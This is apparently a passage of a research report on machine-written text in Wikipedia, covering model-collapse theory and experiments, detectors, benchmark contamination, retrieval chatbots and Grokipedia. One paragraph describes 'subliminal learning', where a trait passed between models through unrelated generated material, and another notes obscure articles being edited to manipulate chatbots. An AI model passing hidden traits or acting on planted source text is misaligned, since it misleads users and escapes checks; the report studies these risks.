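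The linear regression result is just as ambiguous. Under accumulation, the error rises by up to 64%, which counts as collapse if any increase qualifies, but not if the error must grow without limit. Wu and colleagues use another standard, comparing the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. The accumulating model's error is about 15 times that of the comparison model after ten rounds and more than 160 times after 100.

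*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) says the field still has no general definition of model collapse. A claim that developers can avoid it is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind of damage the speaker means.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that public warnings exaggerate the threat. They give more weight to studies with realistic conditions, such as growing data sets, improving data quality and old data that stays available, and so expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They expect models to lose some rare data, but can't say how much or how quickly. Their judgement of what is realistic affects their conclusion, and some of them also worked on the accumulation paper. Still, the case against assuming that new data replaces old data is strong, since developers don't delete the human text they have each time they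 train a model.

Reassuring results about average error don't extend to rare facts. A model could lose information about thousands of villages while its average error hardly changed. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work linking how data accumulates to the loss of rare content or variety. This is a serious gap for Wikipedia, because most of its articles are about obscure subjects.

### How well the assumptions fit Wikipedia

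Wikipedia resembles accumulation more than replacement, because developers can still use dumps from before ChatGPT.

However, a single dump doesn't accumulate text this way, because it leaves out earlier versions of articles. If an editor has a chatbot rewrite a paragraph, the next dump contains the new wording instead of the human version. A developer who uses only the newest dump is therefore replacing human text with model output for that paragraph, even though the revision history still has the original. Mixing dumps from several years would bring the training data closer to the conditions of the accumulation theorem, but it would also include outdated statements.

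Developers also can't always train on everything they have collected. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a compromise in which data accumulates but each model trains on a sample of it. The error seemed to stabilise in experiments, but the researchers knew of no proof that it always would.

Volunteers' corrections make Wikipedia safer to train on than most of the theory assumes. Barzilai and Shamir analyse unchecked data, but cite other work in which even a little feedback based on the truth substantially reduces the risk. Editors provide such feedback when they compare a claim with its source. In the formula from Dohmatob and colleagues, if editors removed nine-tenths of the machine-written text, its share would fall about tenfold and its effect on the error about a hundredfold.

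That calculation assumes the remaining text is no worse than what editors removed. Editors often notice a page because of its style, so the text they miss may be fluent but wrong. Removing the obvious cases would then reduce *p* but increase *c*². Correcting only a passage's style would leave *c*² almost unchanged.

The variety of chatbots might also reduce the harm. If *k* models contribute equal amounts of text and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the second term in Dohmatob's formula falls from *p*²*c*² to *p*²*c*²/*k*. With four models, that term is a quarter as large. There is no reduction if the models make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same web pages or from each other. Chatbots share many habits of style, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

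Most of the theorems assume the truth stays the same, whereas Wikipedia has to keep up with elections, deaths and discoveries. New human writing can restore a fact that models have lost, which is impossible under pure replacement. But an archive from 2022 doesn't include the winner of a 2026 election. For recent events, the protection from accumulation depends on a continuing supply of new human text.

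Unlike text in a closed loop, chatbot text on Wikipedia can also contain new information. If an editor asks a chatbot to summarize a newspaper report, the summary may include facts that were not in the chatbot's training data, and a later model could learn them from the Wikipedia article. The theory of recursive training therefore applies better to text that a chatbot writes from memory than to a checked summary of a new source.

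For a large general-purpose model, most of the synthetic text probably comes from sources other than Wikipedia. An unfiltered web crawl at the 10% rate that Pew Research Center measured would contribute about 100,000 synthetic tokens per million. A Wikipedia dump that was 5% machine-written and made up the same share of the training data as in Olmo 3 would contribute about 20, so cleaning it up would barely change the total.

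Overall shares are a weaker guide for an obscure subject or a small language, where Wikipedia may supply much of the text. The Greenlandic edition met few of the favourable assumptions because it had little human text and hardly anyone to correct mistakes. If a developer relied on such an edition to train a model in its language, *p* could be close to 1, and the model would learn most of the translation software's errors along with the language.

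## What training experiments have found

The best-known experiment on model collapse used text from Wikipedia. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of about 2 million tokens from articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated Good or Featured. They used the model to generate a synthetic version of the whole collection, trained the next model on that version, and repeated the process up to a ninth generation.

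### Nine generations of WikiText-2

The researchers cut WikiText-2 into passages of 64 tokens and had the current model continue each one for another 64 tokens. These continuations became the next training set, which was the same size as the original. A model that made no mistakes would have reproduced WikiText-2.

On real Wikipedia text, OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115 before the extra training and 34 after it. Later generations did worse when the researchers kept none of the original text. The paper shows each generation's score only in a graph and describes the decline in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or an increase of 20 to 28 points. Either way, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text better than the original OPT-125M did, so they had learned something from synthetic text alone.

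In a second version of the experiment, each new training set included a random 10% of the original passages, and performance fell only slightly. These models also went through their training data ten times instead of five, so the original passages may not account for all of the difference.

The output got much stranger than the perplexity figures suggest. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models lost variety, mostly writing sequences to which the first model would have given a high probability. They also made new errors, writing a growing number of sequences that the first model would hardly ever have produced. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and roughly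 doubled the perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the effect worse. Beam search follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable one. Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so their text includes more of the less likely wordings.

The experiment used OPT-125M, a small model; GPT-3, released in 2020, has 1,400 times as many parameters. The researchers started each round from a pretrained model and decided against training larger ones from scratch because of the energy it would take. One model family generated all the synthetic text, which made up at least nine-tenths of every later training set, and nobody checked it. On Wikipedia, an editor would probably have removed the text about jackrabbits. The experiment shows that a closed loop can ruin a small model within a few rounds, but it doesn't show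 how a small share of machine-written articles affects a large model.

### Adding to the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing training data with accumulating it. They trained small models, with 9 million to 126 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous one or was added to it.

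The researchers' smallest model had a perplexity of 6.2 on held-out stories after training on the original collection. Under replacement, perplexity rose to 10.9 by the fourth model and 18.4 by the tenth. Under accumulation, the fourth model's perplexity was 5.7, slightly better than the first's. These figures are converted from the reported losses, which are logarithms of perplexity.

Sampling temperature made a large difference. Those models wrote at a temperature of 1, which leaves their word probabilities unchanged. At 0.3, which strongly favours the most probable words, perplexity under replacement rose to about 340 by the fourth model and 19,000 by the tenth. With accumulation, it stayed below 6 even at 0.3.

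Models trained on accumulated data did better than the first model partly because they had more training text, but synthetic stories were a poor substitute for original ones. The smallest model had a perplexity of 12.9 after one pass over a fifth of TinyStories. By the fourth round, with three synthetic batches added, its perplexity was 9.8. Training on the original fifth alone for three passes gave a perplexity of 7.3.

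GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original stories in TinyStories. The experiment therefore tests whether a chain of models can preserve the patterns in its starting text, not what happens when machine-written text enters a collection of human writing. Children's stories also contain few rare facts that a model could lose. In a similar experiment on pictures of faces, accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated images.

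Some of the same researchers tested much larger models in *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. Over ten rounds, error on real examples rose when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, and stayed stable when the new data was added to it.

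Researchers also tested accumulation with models trained on a fixed-size random sample of the data. By the tenth round, only about a tenth of the sample was original. Error usually levelled off, but at a higher level than when models trained on all the accumulated data.

The same paper varied the mixture of real and synthetic examples for the 2-billion-parameter model. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand synthetic ones reduced the error slightly. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always increased the error, and a purely real set could beat a mixed one with ten times as many real examples. The synthetic examples came from a version of the same model, so the model could learn little from them. Kazdan and colleagues nevertheless consider collapse unlikely in practice, because people keep writing new text and developers filter what they collect.

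*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT model on WikiText-103, a much larger collection of Wikipedia text than WikiText-2. The model's output lost variety when no new real text was added, but when each round included even a modest amount, variety held up and perplexity on real text kept improving.

### Variety and facts

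Average perplexity doesn't reliably show what a model has lost, so newer experiments measure the output more directly. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of output over 50 generations of OPT-125M, starting from 1,000 short passages of software documentation. After the first round, the only real text they kept was the prompts.

A separate program converted each of the model's answers into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. If *M* is the matrix with one column per answer, the measure is the logarithm of the determinant of *G* = *MM*ᵀ, which equals

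log |*G*| = log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ₃₈₄

Each λ shows how much the answers spread out in one direction. If the answers become more alike, many of the λ's shrink and the sum falls.

When every generation started from the original OPT-125M and trained only on the latest synthetic text, the sum over 384 directions fell by 151, which leaves a typical λ at about two-thirds of its starting value. Nearly all of the fall came in the first five generations, after which the sum moved up and down without a clear trend. When each generation instead continued from the previous one's weights, the sum fell by 1,537, which leaves a typical λ at about 2% of its starting value.

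Gu and colleagues consider the second version more realistic. It resembles repeated updates to an existing model, but a developer who pretrains a new model from scratch carries over only the data. The large difference between the two versions suggests that experiments can exaggerate the harm from synthetic text by repeatedly fine-tuning the same model. A second measure in the paper, a cautious upper bound, stayed near zero during the severe collapse, so monitoring tools can also fail to detect the problem.

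Neither measure checks whether the answers are true. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) partly checks this in two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, over four generations. The models became less accurate at naming diseases and chemicals, and the supplied research text supported fewer of their answers. Some other measures did not get worse.

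*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on "knowledge collapse", in which models kept writing grammatical, confident text long after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. A developer who judges training text by its fluency could therefore keep the most harmful kind, which is fluent but inaccurate.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Synthetic share of training data | Result |
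|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million | 100% | Worse at predicting Wikipedia text |
| Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million | about 90% | Slightly worse |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | 9–126 million | 100% | Loss up by 0.53–0.66 at the fourth model |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | 9–126 million | 75% at the fourth model | Loss down by 0.07–0.14 |
| Kazdan and colleagues | 2–27 billion | 100% | Loss rose over ten rounds |
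| Kazdan and colleagues | 2–27 billion | 90% at the tenth model | Loss stable |
| Gu and colleagues | 125 million | 100% | Variety fell, much faster when weights carried over |

### Synthetic text that developers make on purpose

Developers also generate training text deliberately, and some of it improves their models. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mostly researchers at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models from scratch. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens of text. The natural text was unfiltered English from Common Crawl, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral generated the synthetic text.

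A language model generated text in two ways. It rephrased existing web pages, either as questions and answers or as clear, well-organised prose in the style of sources such as Wikipedia. It also wrote new textbook chapters on subjects taken from web pages, without following an existing text. The researchers then tested how well the trained models predicted human-written text from 14 collections and WikiText-103.

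| Synthetic text | One-third of the mixture | Two-thirds | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages | Better than web text alone | Similar to one-third | No better than web text alone |
| Textbook chapters | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Worse than web text alone | Much worse |

A model trained on a large dataset that was one-third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than a model trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was generally around 30%, and high shares worked less well for larger models. Using a generator with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better training text.

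These gains may be smaller for a commercial developer. Raw Common Crawl is full of menus, advertising and broken text. Rephrasing cleans it up, but ordinary filtering would do some of this without a language model. The researchers also extrapolated their results to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times the largest amount they trained on. The study covers only one round, in which a model is trained on another model's text but no further model is trained on its output.

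Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any synthetic text spoils a model. One difference from the recursive experiments is that rephrasing starts from human-written text. The generator changes the wording but takes most of the facts from the original, whereas for a textbook chapter it has to supply them from what it learned in training. The same generator wrote both kinds of text, so its quality can't explain why the textbooks did so much worse, although their narrower style and range of subjects might. Kang and colleagues report that the developers of Microsoft's Phi models, who pioneered textbook-style data, see advantages for reasoning but acknowledge weak factual grounding and a greater risk of invented claims.

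Developers also know which text is synthetic and how much they have added. They can train small models on several mixtures and discard the mixtures that produce poor results. Someone training on a recent Wikipedia dump doesn't have that control, because the machine-written passages are unlabelled and many people chose what to post.

Machine-written Wikipedia text resembles rephrased text when an editor asks a chatbot to tidy a well-sourced paragraph, but is more like a textbook chapter when someone asks for an article about a village and supplies only its name. Wiki Education's audit suggests that much of what its participants pasted in was poorly grounded. Even accurate rephrasing would probably improve Wikipedia text less than web text, because Wikipedia's articles already have the clear style that the rephrasing was meant to produce.

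### Using older dumps

A developer who wants human-written Wikipedia text can use a dump from before ChatGPT's release. Shumailov and colleagues predict that companies with old web crawls will have an advantage over latecomers. For Wikipedia the advantage should be small, since anyone who kept an old dump can share it. Developers can also use the full revision history to reconstruct articles as they were on any earlier date, except for pages that editors have since deleted.

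A 2022 cut-off for training data doesn't guarantee that people wrote the text in small languages. By then, bots had been writing Wikipedia articles for twenty years, and some editions already contained poor machine translations.

The cut-off also discards a lot of good text. About one in ten articles in the English edition is newer than ChatGPT. If 5% to 20% of those are machine-written, a developer who drops them all loses between 4 and 19 human-written articles for every machine-written one removed. The developer also loses four years of corrections and updates to older articles.

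None of the experiments described here measured how much worse this makes a model. Developers can get recent facts from news sites and other web pages, but that text is more likely to be machine-written than Wikipedia's.

Developers could discard less text by dating individual passages instead of whole dumps. Using the revision history, a program could keep every sentence that has not changed since November 2022 and examine only the newer text. This would take much more processing than downloading the latest version, and an old sentence can be out of date, but it would preserve most of the encyclopedia without relying on an AI-text detector.

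### Filtering with detectors

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested filtering in a recursive training loop. They trained a detector and used its scores to choose the training examples, so that text it rated as human was more likely to be chosen. This method, called importance sampling, doesn't require classifying each text as definitely human or machine-generated. It prevented collapse in two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved their performance when there was enough human text to choose from.

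Filtering Wikipedia with a detector would also remove many human-written articles. Suppose 140,000 of 7 million articles are machine-written, which is near the upper end of the earlier estimate, and the detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would remove 112,000 machine-written articles and 68,600 human-written ones. The machine-written share would fall from 2% to about 0.4%, but 38% of the removed articles would be human-written.

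Checking creation dates first would spare many human-written articles. If all the machine-written articles are among the 750,000 created since ChatGPT's release, the developer can run the detector on those alone, removing the same 112,000 machine-written articles but only 6,100 human-written ones. Neither approach deals with short machine-written passages that people have added to older articles, which ready-made detectors often miss.

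SynthSentry, which Myakala and colleagues presented in September 2026, scores a collection of documents as a whole. It calculates how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's perplexity. The idea behind the third statistic is that models tend to agree more about machine-written text. The program then compares these three numbers, *f*, with their average μ in a sample of text from before chatbots:

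*s* = √[(*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)]

Σ describes how much the three numbers normally vary and how they vary together, so a difference that is common among human texts adds less to the score than an unusual one.

In a test on 36 small collections, the score ranked them by their synthetic share with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Vocabulary alone ranked them better, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers had written the synthetic text by hand as repetitive templates, which are much easier to detect than a fluent chatbot article. With real model output, the method scored a random machine-written document above a human one 82% to 96% of the time, but each test used only 12 documents of each kind.

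The choice of threshold matters even more for a reference work. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text, SynthSentry flagged 21% of encyclopedic passages. Setting the threshold from a separate sample of 100 clean documents cut this to 4.4%. Those passages also came from templates, so neither figure measures how often SynthSentry would wrongly flag real Wikipedia articles.

The researchers also tested whether removing suspect text would restore a model's knowledge. They put eight facts about invented subjects into a collection that was 70% synthetic, removed increasing amounts of the highest-scoring text, and trained a small model on the rest. The model learned nearly all the facts even without filtering, so there was little lost knowledge to restore. When they removed three-quarters of the text, the model learned two fewer facts in each version of the test, because the filter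 had begun to delete the documents that contained them. The same mistake could remove the only Wikipedia article on an obscure subject.

SynthSentry's measured processing time was 3,674 to 7,047 hours on a single CPU core per billion tokens. At that rate, screening the 3.69 billion tokens that Olmo 3's developers had from Wikipedia and Wikibooks would take about 14 to 26 hours on 1,000 cores, which a large laboratory could manage. Screening a training set of several trillion tokens would take more than a thousand times as long on the same cores, though graphics processors should reduce both times.

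*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another filter, which must first be trained on some samples labelled as good or bad. The filter then selects samples that pull the next model's estimates back towards the right values. The experiment used numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so it gives little evidence of how the method would work on text.

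### Keeping records of where text came from

Detectors would matter less if text came with a record of its origin. Shumailov and colleagues call for companies that build and deploy language models to share this information. Wikipedia already has some of it. Editors mark suspected articles with a template and sometimes mention a chatbot when they remove text, so a developer could exclude the marked pages and compare the rest with the clean-up lists. The usual cleaning programs make this harder because they remove templates before training.

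Good records could also reveal things that a fact-check can't. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate material unrelated to owls, and trained another copy of the original model on that material. The second model also came to prefer owls. The effect did not appear when the two models had different origins, and the training material was far more concentrated than a Wikipedia dump would be. The experiments are weak evidence of a danger from Wikipedia, but they show that checking every statement may not remove everything one model can pass to another.

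### The missing Wikipedia experiment

None of these experiments varied only the machine-written share of Wikipedia. The two that used WikiText come closest, but their synthetic text was a model's continuation of existing articles rather than articles people post with a chatbot's help. Kang and colleagues varied the machine-written share carefully, but they did so in web text.

For a direct test, researchers could take a Wikipedia dump from November 2022 and replace 1%, 5% or 20% of the articles with chatbot-written versions on the same subjects. They would then pretrain identical models on the original and altered dumps, keeping the rest of the training data the same. The replacements should include the faults that editors find in practice, such as claims their sources don't support. Another version of the dump could include only what survives a normal clean-up.

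An ordinary benchmark would probably miss the effect, because Wikipedia is such a small part of a training mixture like Olmo 3's. The researchers would need to ask each model about the villages, beetles and minor officials whose articles they had replaced, and compare its answers with its answers about similar subjects whose articles they had not changed.

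## Effects on benchmarks and on chatbots that look things up

Machine-written text on Wikipedia could cause problems even if no developer trained a model on it. Researchers take test questions and correct answers from Wikipedia, and many chatbots now search the web and read current articles before they reply.

### Tests built from Wikipedia

Several well-known benchmarks for language models use text from Wikipedia or its sister sites.

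| Test | The model's task | What comes from Wikimedia text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Answer a question about a paragraph | The paragraph, which contains the answer |
| Natural Questions | Answer a question that someone typed into Google | The answer, which people marked in a Wikipedia article |
| FEVER | Decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither | The claims and the evidence |
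| FLORES | Translate a sentence | The English sentences |
| WikiCollide | Decide whether a statement contradicts anything else on Wikipedia | The statements and the evidence |

The newest of these is WikiCollide, which Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues built from a November 2024 Wikipedia dump (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, 2025). Researchers also often check chatbots' answers against Wikipedia to find invented statements.

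A model can do well on such a test just because its training data included the text. Most large models were trained on Wikipedia, and many were probably trained on the published questions and answers too. This problem is older than ChatGPT and would exist even if people had written every article.

Machine-written text can also skew translation tests, which score a system by comparing its output with a reference translation. If a language model wrote the reference, systems that translate in a similar style will score higher, even if a bilingual reader would find their translations no better. In question-answering tests, a false statement in an article can become a wrong answer in the key. The test then penalizes a model that answers correctly and rewards one that learned the false statement from the same article.

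Researchers normally don't change a test's text after publishing it. SQuAD came out in 2016, so no chatbot wrote its paragraphs. But these tests become outdated as editors correct articles and facts change. WikiContradict, a 2024 test, took its examples from passages that editors had tagged as contradictory. Semnani and colleagues found that editors had since resolved many of the contradictions, which made the test's labels less accurate. Older tests are also more likely to be in a model's training data, so researchers need new questions, and they have to use recent articles to write questions about recent events.

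### Wrong answers in existing tests

Semnani and colleagues measured how often English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 single-fact statements at random from the dump and checked them with CLAIRE, a program that uses a language model to search for conflicting passages. CLAIRE flagged 44 statements, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. The margin of error is ±1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence, which doesn't account for contradictions that CLAIRE missed.

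The same method found contradictions behind 4.0% of the questions in AmbigQA, a 2020 test, and 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS, a 2021 successor to FEVER. For example, FEVEROUS includes the claim that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a French title in 1515, but a table elsewhere on Wikipedia wrongly dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A model that found the table could reject the claim and be marked wrong.

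When articles contradict each other, a test's answer key may still match the correct one. But if 4% of the key's answers were wrong, a model that was always right would score 96%, and a model that scored 98% would have to give some of the key's wrong answers.

Both tests predate ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused these contradictions. Machine-written text would add to errors that already existed. CLAIRE would miss many of a chatbot's mistakes, because it can find a false statement only if another passage on Wikipedia conflicts with it. If a chatbot invents a detail about an obscure beetle, probably no other article contradicts it.

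### Rewriting a translation test

Huang and colleagues estimated from word counts that language models had affected about 1% of the text in certain categories. They also simulated how heavier use might affect benchmarks. They kept the English sentences in FLORES but replaced the human translations in 11 languages with ones by GPT-4o-mini. Then they scored three translation systems (Meta's NLLB, Google's mT5 and a group of models from Helsinki-NLP) against both sets of translations.

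One of their measures, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference:

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p₁p₂p₃p₄*)^(1/4)

Here *pₙ* is the share of *n*-word sequences in the system's output that also appear in the reference, and *B* lowers the score if the output is too short. A correct synonym doesn't count as a match, so if the reference is "the council rejected the plan" and a system writes "the council turned down the plan", only two of the output's five word pairs match.

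Translation models usually scored higher when GPT-4o-mini had written the references, and their ranking sometimes changed. In French, Helsinki-NLP scored higher than NLLB against the human translations (88.39 to 87.04) but lower against the machine-written ones (89.40 to 96.75).

This reversal depends on the measure. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words in context, so a synonym can still earn credit. By that measure, both systems' French scores rose by 0.027, and Helsinki-NLP stayed slightly ahead, at 0.942 to 0.937.

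The BLEU figures may be unreliable because they are far above what translation systems normally score on FLORES. The paper also reports two different increases for mT5 in German, from 30.24 to 44.18 in one place and from 71.52 to 80.09 in another. BERTScore rose for all three systems in every language reported, so the evidence that scores become inflated is stronger than the evidence for the size of the inflation.

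The simulation resembles human translators secretly using a chatbot more than it resembles machine-written Wikipedia articles. FLORES takes only its English sentences from Wikimedia sites, and people translated them. If a chatbot had written the English, the reference translations could still be human work, and Huang and colleagues did not test that case. They also replaced every reference at once. Replacing 5% of the French references would have raised the average BERTScore by only about 0.001.

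### Rewriting the passages a chatbot reads

Huang and colleagues' second simulation tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for passages related to a question and adds them to a model's prompt. The collection consisted of articles from 2020 to 2024 on Wikinews, Wikimedia's news site. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote multiple-choice questions about the original articles. Language models then rewrote the articles, with the instruction "Revise the following news".

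The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini correctly answered the 1,857 questions it had written itself, with all five years combined. When given no article text, it answered 74.9% correctly.

| Version of the articles | With three retrieved passages | With the whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 95.9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 95.5% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.7% | 88.0% |
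| Rewritten by Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 93.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's rewriting made almost no difference. With retrieved passages, Gemini 1.5 Flash's rewriting lowered scores by nearly 5 points, which erased about two-fifths of the benefit of retrieval. The drop was only about 2 points with the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

Accuracy fell mainly because the rewritten articles left out or blurred details. One original article gave March 11, 2021 as the date the International Space Station released a pallet of old batteries. The rewritten version gave only "March 2021", and the answering model chose March 8. Another rewritten article omitted the type of aircraft that helped rescue a ship's crew, so it no longer contained the answer to a question about the aircraft.

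The retrieval program was fairly weak. In every year, DeepSeek-V3, another model in the test, did worse on the same questions with three retrieved passages than with no text. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a modern search product.

The experiment also differs greatly from how people edit Wikipedia. It used short news reports, and a model rewrote all of them with no one checking the results. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had rewritten only 1% of the collection, the average loss across all questions would be about 0.05 points, but the loss on questions about the rewritten reports would be just as large. The basic copyedits that English Wikipedia still allows should preserve more detail than a full rewrite.

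Real editing can also do more harm than the simulation. The models in the experiment started from a complete, human-written report, so the main risk was losing information. A chatbot that writes an article from memory can add false statements, which the experiment did not test.

### Chatbots that read current articles

A model trained on a Wikipedia dump can be years behind the live site, but a chatbot with web search can summarise an article that someone changed this week. Some search services use stored copies that are slightly out of date.

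Chatbots take in new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets for manipulation, according to Wiki Education's account of its September 2026 panel. The account gives no example of this and no figure for how long chatbots take to pick up an edit. The best-documented case of a chatbot drawing on a machine-written encyclopedia involves Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia discussed below.

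Corrections can spread just as fast. Once an editor removes a false sentence, later searches should find the corrected article, while a model trained on the sentence may keep repeating it until its developer retrains it. For chatbots that look things up, the harm therefore depends on how long the sentence stays online. If a chatbot uses an article in 20 answers a day and a false sentence stays up for 12 days, up to 240 answers could repeat it.

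### How often chatbots cite Wikipedia

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the simulations, sent 11,000 real Google queries to several AI systems for their paper *Answer Bubbles*. GPT-4o-mini with web search cited Wikipedia for 49% of the queries, more than any other site. The share ranged from 35% for business to 74% for music. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, cited Wikipedia for 28%, though only 57.8% of queries produced an overview. The AI summaries also used more of Wikipedia's content than of most other sources they cited.

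Those percentages are probably higher than they would be for everyday queries, because the test queries came from Natural Questions, which includes only queries for which Google ranked a Wikipedia article near the top.

GPT-4o-mini also used fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", with search than without it. They made up 1.5% of its text with search and 2.5% without. This doesn't show that the answers were more confident than the articles they drew on. But readers of a chatbot's answer may not see the warning that editors have placed on a suspect article, and the wording may give them little reason to doubt the answer.

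Wikipedia was also the most cited site in *Synthetic Sources?*, which put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Wikipedia received only 3.6% of all citations, but the share of answers that cite a site is usually much higher than the site's share of citations. If a chatbot cites ten pages per answer and includes one Wikipedia article in every third answer, Wikipedia receives 3.3% of the citations. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) also places Wikipedia among the most cited sources for most of the four assistants it covers.

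*Synthetic Sources?* also tested the cited pages with the detector Pangram, which flagged 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages (1.3%), compared with about 16% of all the pages that could be checked. The Wikipedia figure is within the earlier estimate of 0.5% to 2% for the whole English edition. However, a score for a whole page can miss a single machine-written paragraph.

Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of how often people encounter this text. If a chatbot cites one Wikipedia page in 49% of its answers, and 1.3% of those pages are machine-written, about 0.6% of its answers cite a machine-written one. Other websites are a much larger source of machine-written text for chatbots.

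Wikipedia's share of citations by AI assistants depends heavily on what people ask, and it may be falling. Limy, a company that tracks these citations, counted 7.6 billion across 977 accounts, and only 0.39% were to Wikipedia. Commercial customers are probably most interested in questions about products and brands, for which Wikipedia is less useful. Wikipedia's share fell from 1.46% to 0.22% over a year, mostly in one step between March and April 2026. Limy attributes the decline to OpenAI, where Wikipedia's share of citations dropped from 5.32% to 0.29%. A change in OpenAI's search system or in the questions Limy tracked could explain this.

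### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. xAI's language model Grok generates and revises the articles and assembles their citations (*Epistemic Substitution*, 2025). Readers can't edit the articles, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

Grokipedia copied part of its text from Wikipedia. According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), it had 885,279 articles at launch, and those under a Creative Commons licence were on average 90% similar to the Wikipedia versions. Musk said the team had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. Grok wrote other articles from scratch. Overall, Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's and cite twice as many sources.

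Those extra citations don't necessarily support the text. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's and added that her father had died in May 2021, but the article it cited for this was from 2017.

Grokipedia also shows what happens when a model rewrites real Wikipedia articles on a large scale. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compared 9,279 Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia versions, choosing pages that Grok was likely to have rewritten substantially. They compressed each text with gzip, a common file-compression program, and calculated

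*R* = compressed size / original size

Repetitive text compresses more, so its *R* is lower. The machine-written text compressed more, which suggests that Grok's wording followed more regular patterns, but compression does not measure whether a statement is true. Long texts also tend to compress better than short ones, so the researchers repeated the measurement on progressively longer sections from the start of each article.

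By January 2026, about three months after Grokipedia launched, ChatGPT was citing it. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the *Guardian* in which GPT-5.2 used Grokipedia as a source on the Iranian government's alleged ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell and on the British historian Richard Evans. Evans had reported several false statements in his Grokipedia entry.

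The Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* reports that GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia when asked about better-known controversies, such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol or the HIV/AIDS epidemic. A search engine has many other pages to choose from on those subjects, so Grokipedia may matter most for obscure ones, where other sources are also less likely to contradict a false statement. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that its search uses a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints.

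Storyboard18, an Indian marketing news site, reports an estimate by the marketing firm Profound that Grokipedia received only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. That share had been rising since mid-November. Another firm, Ahrefs, found references to Grokipedia in about 8,600 answers from Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft Copilot and two from Perplexity. These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many answers Ahrefs checked for each product.

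When a chatbot finds the same statement on Wikipedia and Grokipedia, it may seem to have two sources even though one copied the other. If the statement is false, a Wikipedia editor can correct the original but can only suggest a correction to Grok. Grokipedia stopped processing readers' suggestions in the spring of 2026, and Grok stopped making its own changes in late April. Updates resumed in September. The site had also lost much of its visibility in Google's search results in February, so chatbots may now cite it less often than they did in January.

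## Whether people still read and write Wikipedia

When a chatbot or search engine answers a question from a Wikipedia article, the person who asked may never open it. Recursive training is safest when people keep adding new text. Volunteers also remove some of the machine-written text before developers copy the site. Most volunteers presumably started as readers, so a lasting fall in readership could reduce both the new writing and the removal.

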